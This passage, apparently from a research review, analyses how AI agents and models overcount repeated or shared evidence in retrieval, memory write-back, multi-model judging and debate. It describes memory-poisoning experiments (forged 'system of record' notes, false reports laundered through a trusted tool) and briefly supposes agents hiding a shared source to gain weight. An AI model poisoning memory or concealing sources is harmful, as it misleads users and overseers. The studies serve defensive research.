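Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation if the accuracy and calibration figures cover the same questions. If GPT-5 with search had given every answer 100% confidence, its calibration error would equal its error rate, 0.09. Its calibration error was 0.17, so some of its answers must have been more reliable than their stated confidence. The same is true of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

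Kale's comparison also doesn't show which features of the search results affected confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this more directly on two open models with about 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage that supported the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the same topic but didn't support the answer. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same but calibration became much worse.

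Irrelevant passages harm a model's confidence estimates most when no supporting passage accompanies them. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer in 16 attempts. They scored it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. On English questions, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, 0.026 when one of the ten supported the answer, and 0.010 when five did. On Chinese questions, with a different model, going from one supporting document to five worsened the score from 0.078 to 0.150. The experiment didn't vary whether the five supporting documents had independent sources.

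Some measures of confidence also rise when a model copies what it has read. These measures use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words it writes, and copied words are easy to predict. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calls this effect "copy-inflation". In 20 combinations of model and test, scores on one such measure were 82% to 97% of their peak for impossible questions.

These calibration studies don't isolate the effect of a shared source. The repetition studies show that repetition changes answers, but they used fictional or disputed claims, so they can't show how well confidence matched accuracy on real questions. Shao and colleagues come closer by testing instructions to count a source once and comparing the results with an exactly calculated answer.

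The causes need different remedies. A relevance filter can remove an irrelevant passage, but it will keep a copy because the copy is as relevant as the original. Removing copies doesn't help when a single passage is wrong. Liu and colleagues reduced average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.27 in one model by training it to judge whether each passage was useful, but their training rules cover irrelevant and conflicting passages, not repeated ones.

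### Why recognising a shared source isn't enough

In a recognition call, the prompt directly asks the model whether documents share a source. When the model judges a claim, it has to check for this unprompted, and ten documents contain 45 pairs that might share a source. It must then reduce the second document's weight by the right amount, and it can fail at any of these steps.

A short instruction corrected GPT-5.5, so it seems mainly to have failed to check whether the sources were independent or to apply the right definition of independence. This resembles Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, in which most people could do the calculation but didn't notice that they needed to. By contrast, when Krishna and colleagues told Qwen3-4B in one test that the added paper came from the same trial, it still marked the paper as independent corroboration in all five calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the weight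 of reprints when warned about them, but by far too much.

Asking a model how it reached its answer is not a reliable check. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing among about nine documents. Removing documents and asking again is a better test, but it takes an extra run for each document.

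It might help to give the model its own recognition answer before it judges the claim. Krishna and colleagues point out that testing this would need a separate experiment, because their recognition and aggregation calls never shared information. Software could instead group the documents by source before the model reads them, keeping any new details in each one. Trial registration numbers make this possible in medicine, but most web pages and many of the notes an agent writes for itself have no comparable identifier.

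## Agents that retrieve what they wrote earlier

Many agents store their conclusions as well as what they read. In write-back, an agent answers a question from its notes and saves the answer as a new note. The next time it searches, it may find both the new note and the ones it came from. The agent makes these copies itself, whereas copies from outside sources depend on what other people publish. It makes the most copies of the claims it uses most.

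Suppose an agent has one 3-to-1 report that a firm is short of cash. It stores the note "the firm is probably short of cash", which deserves a confidence of 0.75. Later it retrieves the note, uses it in a summary and stores the summary. This can go wrong in three ways:

- **Extra records.** The agent treats the note and the summary as two reports, which takes its confidence to 0.90.
- **A lost hedge.** The summary leaves out "probably". If the agent takes it as certain, its confidence that the firm is paying suppliers late goes to 0.80, when it should be 0.65.
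- **Undue trust in its own words.** The agent counts the claim once and keeps the hedge, but believes the claim more because it wrote it.

Merging duplicate notes won't bring back a missing "probably", and a carefully hedged note can still turn up five times in one search.

### How write-back multiplies a claim

In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) define Memory Echo as the extra exposure an old claim gains in searches when it is processed repeatedly without new independent evidence. In one of their examples, a shopping agent recommended keto bars once and kept restating the recommendation in its notes. When the user later wanted low-carb frozen vegetables, the restatements crowded out the correction and the agent chose the wrong product.

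Their benchmark has 190 questions from four existing collections. For each question, the researchers stored a wrong answer as the old claim, along with some unrelated notes, and compared three histories:

1. The system stored the claim once.
2. It stored the claim, then retrieved it six times without writing anything.
3. It stored the claim, retrieved it six times, and stored a restatement after each retrieval, which left seven records of one claim.

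They then added the same verified correction to all three histories, ran 30 more queries that wrote nothing to memory, and asked a language model for a final answer. They repeated this in four memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem.

Echo Density measures how much of a search result the old claim and its restatements take up. Each position has a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1), so the first five positions weigh 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Then

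Echo Density = (sum of weight × similarity over records descended from the old claim) / (sum of weights over all records),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares a record's meaning with that of the original claim. If a search returns four notes, with the old claim first and three unrelated notes after it, Echo Density is 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) = 0.39. If it returns five notes that all descend from the old claim, with an average similarity of 0.93, Echo Density is 0.93.

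The Decision Contamination Effect measures whether the old claim affects the answer. A judge model, GPT-5.6, scores how well the answer matches the old claim (E) and the correct one (G), each from 0 to 4. The effect is (E − G)/4, or zero if that is negative. An answer that only repeats the old claim scores (4 − 0)/4 = 1. One that mostly matches the old claim but partly reflects the correction might score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

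The ranges below cover the four memory systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers. The first two histories gave the same results, so they share a column.

| | Stored once, or only read | Read and written back |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average Echo Density over the 30 later queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Search finds the correction | 100% | 69–80% |
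| Final answer repeats the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |
| Final answer is correct | 98% | 64–68% |

Writing a claim back after reading it did harm in every system, while reading alone did none. The damage remained after the writes stopped. In A-MEM, Echo Density was 0.660 at the first of the 30 later queries and 0.654 at the last. This is expected, since nothing removed the restatements, but it means that an agent can't fix the problem just by no longer writing claims back. It also has to deal with the notes it already has.

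The agreement between the four systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them, A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem, are closer to one test than to three. They gave identical Echo Densities, to three decimal places, at all 30 later queries.

The benchmark also controlled when restatements were written, storing one in set wording after every retrieval, and the competing notes included an explicit statement that they didn't contain the answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens once the copies exist, and Li and colleagues don't claim to know how often agents create them in practice. On the other hand, many of the old claims were absurd, because each was the answer to a different question. For example, the stored answer to where a woman had moved from was "abstract art". A plausible but outdated claim might be harder for a model to reject.

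High exposure doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one of the four collections, Echo Density was similar for questions that needed a single fact (0.65) and questions that combined several (0.60), but the Decision Contamination Effect was 0.47 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. Each group had only nine or ten questions.

Li and colleagues didn't measure confidence. An agent that treated five restatements of a 3-to-1 report as independent would reach odds of 243 to 1, or a confidence above 0.99. The models may have done something like that, or they may just have missed the correction among the copies. An agent that misses a correction needs better search results, while one that counts copies as independent evidence needs a way to identify them.

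### One record for each source

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, called FPA for "Family-Provenance-Authority", works between the search and the answer:

1. **Family.** Group the records that descend from one source, and let only one record from each group through. Unlike the Belief Engine's similarity filter, this step goes by ancestry and ignores wording.
2. **Provenance.** Once a verified correction replaces a claim, withhold every record descended from that claim, but keep them all in storage. PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, passes a correction along dependency links for a similar purpose.
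3. **Authority.** Tell the model to prefer verified current facts, then check its draft against them. The check can replace the draft with a short passage from the verified evidence.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy rose from 0.825 to 0.920 and the average Decision Contamination Effect fell from 0.106 to 0.030. With Kimi K2.6, accuracy rose from 0.782 to 0.916 and the effect fell from 0.109 to 0.038. The gain was probably larger in the write-back histories alone. DeepSeek's starting accuracy of 0.825 is exactly the average of its accuracy in the read-only histories (0.984) and the write-back histories (0.666), so half of the cases seem to have had no restatements to remove.

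Li and colleagues also tested the steps separately with DeepSeek:

| Steps in use | Accuracy | Answers that repeat the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 10.6% |
| Family only | 0.651 | 9.5% |
| Provenance only | 0.820 | 1.0% |
| Family and provenance | 0.637 | 1.2% |
| Both, plus verified evidence | 0.912 | 3.1% |
| All, plus the final check | 0.920 | 2.8% |

On its own, keeping one record per source made accuracy much worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful context. It also did little to stop the model repeating the old claim. Withholding claims that had been corrected stopped the repetition but didn't give the model the right answer. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from supplying the verified evidence, which in this benchmark is the right answer. I therefore read the 0.920 mainly as a measure of how much a trusted correction helps, and only as weak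 support for counting each source once.

The gains also varied between memory systems. With DeepSeek, accuracy reached 1.000 in A-MEM and Mem0, but rose only from 0.813 to 0.832 in CoM and from 0.829 to 0.850 in LangMem. Li and colleagues say the final check could copy short verified answers in A-MEM and Mem0, though that check added less than one percentage point overall.

FPA relies on correct family labels, which the benchmark provided. A separate test with DeepSeek introduced faults:

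| Condition | Accuracy without FPA | Accuracy with FPA |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and correction complete | 0.604 | 0.629 |
| Faulty family labels | 0.599 | 0.630 |
| Correction missing or unreliable | 0.378 | 0.212 |
| Old claim doesn't conflict with the answer | 0.664 | 0.675 |

Faulty labels made almost no difference, which fits the finding that the family step contributed little. A bad correction did far more damage, because FPA withheld the old records and had nothing reliable to replace them with. FPA can also reduce accuracy when old claims aren't causing errors. It raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.870 on shopping tasks and from 0.585 to 0.850 on medical questions, but lowered it from 0.785 to 0.690 on travel planning, where the model never repeated an outdated answer even without FPA.

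Outside a benchmark, the agent would have to label its own notes as it wrote them. This may be hard, since Tether's model often failed to record dependencies that users had stated in earlier sessions. The labels also allow each record only one parent, but a note that the firm is paying late might rest on both the cash report and the supplier's e-mail. If the agent files the note under the report, retracting the report also hides what the e-mail contributed, while filing it under the e-mail means the report can be counted twice.

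### How hedges disappear

Saving a claim to memory can also change its meaning. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Kwon gave them casual remarks, such as a user mentioning that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator. For all five phrasings tested, both products stored a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A third system, which kept each remark word for word, never did this. Changing the model that extracted facts for Mem0 didn't help much. Each of the four models tested turned at least four of the five phrasings into flat statements.

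To see whether this mattered, Kwon had a second agent use the stored note to decide whether to grant Alice's requests, refuse them or refer them to someone else. Alice was actually a "viewer", with few permissions. The table shows how often three of the five main models wrongly granted a request with different wordings of the note.

| Note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
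| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 68% |

The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests in the test. A flat statement had the same effect with or without an official source. "Probably" made a large difference, but "reportedly" made almost none, although a careful writer would use it for second-hand information. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did discount such hearsay wording and granted only 5% of requests based on it.

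This can also happen when nobody plants a false remark. In another test, Alice lost her administrator status in a session that neither memory product had access to. Both products kept her old promotion as a plain fact, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated the note and the model granted none. Each figure is based on only 16 requests.

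Losing a hedge also speeds up the loop in which belief in the cash shortage and belief in the late payments support each other. If the agent stores its inference as "the firm is paying suppliers late" and later mistakes it for an observation, its confidence in the cash shortage rises from 0.75 to 0.92 in one step instead of over three passes round the loop.

Kwon tried several repairs. Attaching the label "unverified" to a flat statement cut wrong grants in the Mem0 test from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the agent not to trust the note stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to someone else, even when the note was correct. Telling the extracting model to keep the speaker's doubt in the sentence itself worked better. Wrong grants based on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident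 from the start.

Giving the agent a second source worked best. When it could check a staff directory, it approved the legitimate requests and no others. But the directory was always right, and it was a separate record. A second note derived from the same remark would have agreed with the first even if the remark was wrong.

These tests are small and artificial, and most of the models are old. But once a product has recorded someone's claim as a fact, the agent can't tell that it was only a claim unless the original text survives somewhere. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Supermemory keeps the source passage, while Mastra rewrites its log and keeps no record of where its observations came from once it has condensed them. The paper describes a rival product, which stores raw sources separately from the agent's inferences.

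### Limiting trust by source

An agent could instead give less weight to claims from doubtful sources, however confidently they are worded. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests this in a system called Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a company uses. Each new report has a reliability r between 0 and 1:

r = the lower of (trust in the channel, confidence of the wording).

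Cautious wording can lower a report's reliability score, but no wording can raise it above the limit for its channel. Without that limit, confident wording can make false reports seem reliable. When Singh wrote false reports in an authoritative style, a model that judged reliability from the text gave them an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. A memory product that removes hedges would raise scores in the same way, even if nobody intended to deceive.

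Singh simulated a belief that rested on four trusted reports, then added up to 50 false ones from a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The system never adopted the false value, but a version that went by majority always did once there were 10 or more false reports. Versions that kept the latest value or judged reliability from wording alone always adopted it after a single false report.

The formula counts every copy of a report as new evidence, so it resists repetition only when the agent considers the source unreliable. When a fact has two possible values, a report with reliability r has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r). At a reliability of 0.2 the ratio is 0.25, so each report counts against what it claims, and 50 copies only strengthen the original belief. At 0.5 the ratio is 1 and copies have no effect. At 0.55 the ratio is 1.22, and 50 copies multiply to about 23,000, enough to outweigh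 four opposing reports with a reliability of 0.9 (9⁴, or 6,561). In Singh's simulations, the defence likewise held at any volume up to a trust level of 0.5 and failed above roughly 0.55.

A more serious problem arises when an agent saves notes on what it reads, because a note can seem more reliable than its source. Singh found that false reports succeeded every time if they first passed through a tool the agent trusted and took on that tool's trust level. An agent's own memory can easily have the same effect. The agent might summarize a doubtful web page and later trust the summary because it wrote it. The attack failed when the claim kept the trust level of its original source, but Singh tested this in a simulation and didn't build the tracking that a real agent would need.

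The limit also blocks true corrections that arrive through a low-trust channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. All of these tests used artificial data, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand.

### Seeing one's own answer

Even a single, correctly worded note can mislead an agent that recognises it as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". They sometimes added advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. They calculated confidence from the probabilities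 the model gave to each option, so they could measure its initial confidence without recording it in the conversation.

Most of the results come from testing Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. Without advice, its confidence was on average almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

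A model's own earlier answer contains no new evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. If an agent's confidence rose by 0.21 from 0.75, it would reach 0.96, the same as if it had started at even odds and counted one 3-to-1 report three times.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. On a very easy task, the model usually changed a visible answer that the researchers had replaced with a wrong one, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. The effect also remained when the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. But it disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. The model being tested changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

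I think presenting old notes as someone else's could backfire for an agent with many notes, even if it reduces the agent's special attachment to its own conclusions. In the same study, the model gave agreeing advice about 1.1 times the weight that Bayes' rule assigns to an independent adviser. If the agent retrieved its own conclusion labeled as another model's opinion, it might count that conclusion as a second source. It would be safer to tell the agent both that the note is old and which evidence it came from.

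The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. The model followed opposing advice 85% of the time when its answer was hidden, compared with 39% when the answer was visible. Hiding an agent's old conclusions therefore removes its bias toward them but leaves it more likely to overreact to disagreement.

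GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers more when those answers were visible to them. These models are now well out of date, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The study doesn't show how newer models treat a long note from an earlier session, which may not be obviously their own work.

### AI-written pages in search results

The loop can also run through the web, when an AI system writes a page and a search assistant later cites it as a source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detection program, Pangram, classified about 16% of them as AI-written. The share ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot.

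Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their result as a lower bound because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The result still depends on a single detector.

An AI-written page may be accurate, and it may report something new. The audit didn't trace where the pages got their information, so it can't show how often an assistant cites a reworded version of a source it has already used, or of its own earlier output. Factually.co, one of the sites with the most AI-written pages among the citations, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". If such a site summarises a news report and an assistant cites both, the reader sees two sources, though both rest on the same report. The assistant may not be able to tell either, because any record of where the summary came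 from would be in another system.

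## Many agents reporting on one document

A single system can also lose track of where evidence came from. A program that coordinates several agents may give them all the same document, collect their reports and treat their agreement as confirmation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has studied the firm's accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, the analysts offer different and detailed arguments, but all three took them from the same credit-rating report. Both groups cast three votes for default, though the second has only one source.

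### When a report adds nothing

In a Sybil attack on a computer network, one participant poses as many. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it carries no further information about the question, given the reports an agent has already admitted. In symbols,

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

Θ is the unknown answer, R is the set of reports already admitted, and Z is the new report. The left-hand side is called conditional mutual information, and it is the average amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. If this amount is zero, Z should leave the probability of Θ unchanged.

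Whether a report adds anything therefore depends on what is already in R. In the example of the two journalists who relied on one analyst, the second story added a little evidence, so it was not an epistemic Sybil, though an exact reprint of the first would be. If the agent had already read the analyst's own note, neither story would add anything, because both could only repeat or garble its verdict.

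A related result limits what any number of reports can add. If agents write their reports using only a body of evidence E, the reports together can't hold more information about Θ than E does:

I(Θ; all the reports) ≤ I(Θ; E).

The reports can't be more informative about the firm than E is. Anyone who has E could write the same reports without learning anything else about the firm, so if the reports were more informative, that person could learn more about the firm just by rewriting the document. Bara calls this limit "no-minting", and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

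This limit holds only if the agents use nothing but the document. A language model that summarises a memo may correct a figure using something it learned in training, and its report then draws on a second source.

### Identical reports, different answers

Bara also proves that no method can always tell copying from independent agreement using the reports alone. Suppose two agents each say that a firm is short of cash, the claim started with a probability of 0.50, and each agent is right three times in four. The same two reports should raise the probability to 0.75 if the second agent copied the first, but to 0.90 if the agents worked independently.

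A method that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, because the reports are identical. Any number it gives will be off by at least 0.075 in one of the cases, and 0.825 is off by exactly that much in both. Picking a number at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one case is still 0.075 or more.

Knowing how often agents copy would help on average. If half of all pairs include a copier, the right figure for an agreeing pair is 0.81. It is below the midpoint because copiers always agree, so more than half of agreeing pairs include one. But 0.81 is still too high for every pair with a copier and too low for every other pair.

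A record of each report's sources can show whether agents relied on the same document or on different ones, but it can't prove that their reports are independent. For example, two surveys with no document in common may have questioned the same unusual group of people. Agents may also hide a shared source if independent reports carry more weight.

### The effective number of reports

Most reports on one document fall between exact copies and independent evidence. To measure how much they are worth, suppose each of k reports estimates a quantity, such as the cash a firm holds. Each report's error has variance v (the average squared error), and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of the k reports then has an error variance of

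(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of n independent reports would have an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, k reports count as k independent reports, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. For any value in between, the effective number rises with k but never exceeds 1/ρ.

Each report on a document contains the document's error, which all the agents share, and the agent's own error in reading it. If the agents misread independently, ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the document's error.

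Suppose a document's figure for the firm's cash is typically wrong by £3 million, and each agent typically misreads that figure by £4 million. The variances are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, so a single report is typically wrong by £5 million and ρ is 9/25, or 0.36.

| Agents reading the document | Effective number | Typical error of their average | Typical error if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
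| 1 | 1 | £5.0m | £5.0m |
| 4 | 1.92 | £3.6m | £2.5m |
| 16 | 2.50 | £3.2m | £1.25m |
| No limit | 2.78 | £3.0m | £0 |

Averaging the reports of more agents reduces the error from misreadings, but not the error in the document itself. Two agents who each read a different document of this quality would have a typical error of £3.54 million, slightly less than the £3.61 million for four agents who read the same document.

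The formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated, but only approximate for other kinds of evidence. Some systems already use it to discount reports with a common origin. At a correlation of 0.3, it gives three reports the weight of 1.88 independent ones, while Shao and colleagues' model of agreeing reports gave 1.70.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

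Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. In the main experiments, a small Claude model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave the revenue of one division, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third division's growth since the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total from these figures. That total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so even a correct calculation would give a somewhat wrong estimate.

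Two formulas then each combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive formula treated every report as independent, while the source-aware formula accounted for which reports came from the same memo.

The naive interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report on a memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The interval kept shrinking as reports arrived, but the estimate hardly improved. The source-aware formula's intervals contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time.

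Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the naive interval was right 40.0% of the time and the source-aware interval 86.0%. With 16 memos, one for each report, each interval was right 92.7% of the time. The naive formula therefore failed because the reports shared a memo, not simply because there were many of them.

The source-aware formula still fell short of 95% because it assumed that each call misread the memo independently. Calls to the same model tended to misread a memo in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72. Averaging 32 reports cut the error variance from 9,177 to only 7,510, whereas independent misreadings would have cut it to 2,678. Once Bara's formula allowed for this correlation, its intervals were right 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. Bara added the correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated the correlation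 from a separate set of companies.

Repeated reports add much less information when agents share misreadings. With Bara's estimates, the formula for the effective number gives 2.85 for 32 reports if the misreadings are independent, but only 1.22 if they are correlated at 0.72. A more accurate model wouldn't make extra readings more useful, because if every agent read the memo perfectly, every report would contain the same figure and one would be enough.

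The experiment used one small model and one kind of memo. Formulas combined the 32 reports, so the experiment doesn't show what a language model would conclude from reading them all.

### A filter that follows the wording

Bara also tested a duplicate filter, which grouped reports whose explanations had similar meanings and counted each group once. Each test used four reports from either one memo or four. Bara replaced the model's explanations with stock text in either similar or different wording and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

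Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four altered it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from no effect. At the similarity threshold Bara chose in advance, the filter wrongly merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. At every other threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

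This test was deliberately hard. The stock text contained nothing from the memos, so its wording gave no clue to the source, though in practice wording often does. The result doesn't show how often ordinary reports would mislead such a filter.

### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes, so using several of them does not rule out shared misreadings.

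In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

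Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key.

In the most striking pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. If two such models each read a different document and made the same mistake, a record of the documents would show two independent sources.

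Several studies have used the effective-number formula to work out how much this matters when models act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and at the same average correlation no panel, however large, could exceed about 2.6. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

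Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings, though, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a similar effect among 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family provided more independent evidence than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the strongest dependence among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5,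 which all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | The same 6 and 5 smaller models | 0.19 | 3.83 |

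Adding weaker models doubled the effective number in the last row because they made different mistakes, but the mixed panel of 11 was less accurate than the three leading models in the third row. By majority vote, the three were right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%. The effective number measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a group of independent but poor judges can still be less accurate than one good judge.

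Agents that share a model don't always make the same errors. In Bara's experiment, 16 calls to the same model on 16 different memos behaved much like independent reports. The errors were mostly arithmetic slips, which varied from memo to memo. But if a model learned something false in training, it could repeat that mistake on every document it read.

### Debating without new evidence

So far the agents have reported separately. In multi-agent debate, they read each other's answers and arguments, then answer again, usually for several rounds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a group can agree on a wrong answer. The agents may share a model and its errors from the start, or they may conform to the apparent majority view.

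Debate can also make agents more confident when they don't agree. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models on policy questions. After each of three rounds, each side privately gave its probability of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning.

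When each model debated a copy of itself, average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another version, the researchers also told each model that it had an even chance of winning. Average confidence then started at 50.0% but still reached 57.1% by the end. The models seem to have given too much weight to their own arguments. But they stated their confidence after seeing their own latest speech and not their opponent's, which may have contributed to the rise. The models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether they counted the same argument more than once.

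Most debate systems ask agents to find the right answer together, not to defend a side. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that even this kind of debate brings no expected gain when the agents are alike. In its model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

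Suppose five agents all give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so each is right with probability 0.60. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the probability stays at 0.60. Four right answers would raise it to 0.70 and two would lower it to 0.50, but the gains and losses balance on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The result holds whenever an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to.

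The total weight in this example has doubled from 5 to 10, so the next round will change the agents' beliefs less. This happens because the rule treats every answer as a new observation, even though all the answers came from the same starting beliefs.

Voting is different because it doesn't require the agents to influence each other. If the five agents answer independently and then vote, the majority is right with probability 0.68. If a debate first brings them all to the same answer, without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right with probability only 0.60.

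Choi and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, using different forms of debate.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers then changed the debate so that agents tended to keep or adopt the previous round's majority answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to as much as 76.3%, still slightly below the accuracy of a simple vote.

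Debate can do better if something favours correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the truth on average if agents that are right tend to be more confident and the others give confident answers more weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents trained to criticise arguments well. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a response that strongly supports the right answer. Prasad and Nguyen's results suggest that stated confidence may be a poor guide to how much weight an answer should get.

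### What changes during a debate

Agents may change their answers just because someone asks them again. To separate this from the effect of discussion, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debates with "reflection", in which the same agents reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing each other's.

In groups of three copies of a model, debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 points depending on the model. In longer debates, the three agents' answers together provided close to the same amount of evidence as one independent vote. A user who treated unanimity as strong evidence would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

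Batra and colleagues also made agents that were about to change their answers respond immediately, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of these agents already gave their eventual new answer after reading the others' messages, compared with 22.3% in reflection. In many cases, the reasoning they went on to write probably justified a choice they had already made, so counting it as a separate argument for the answer would be a mistake.

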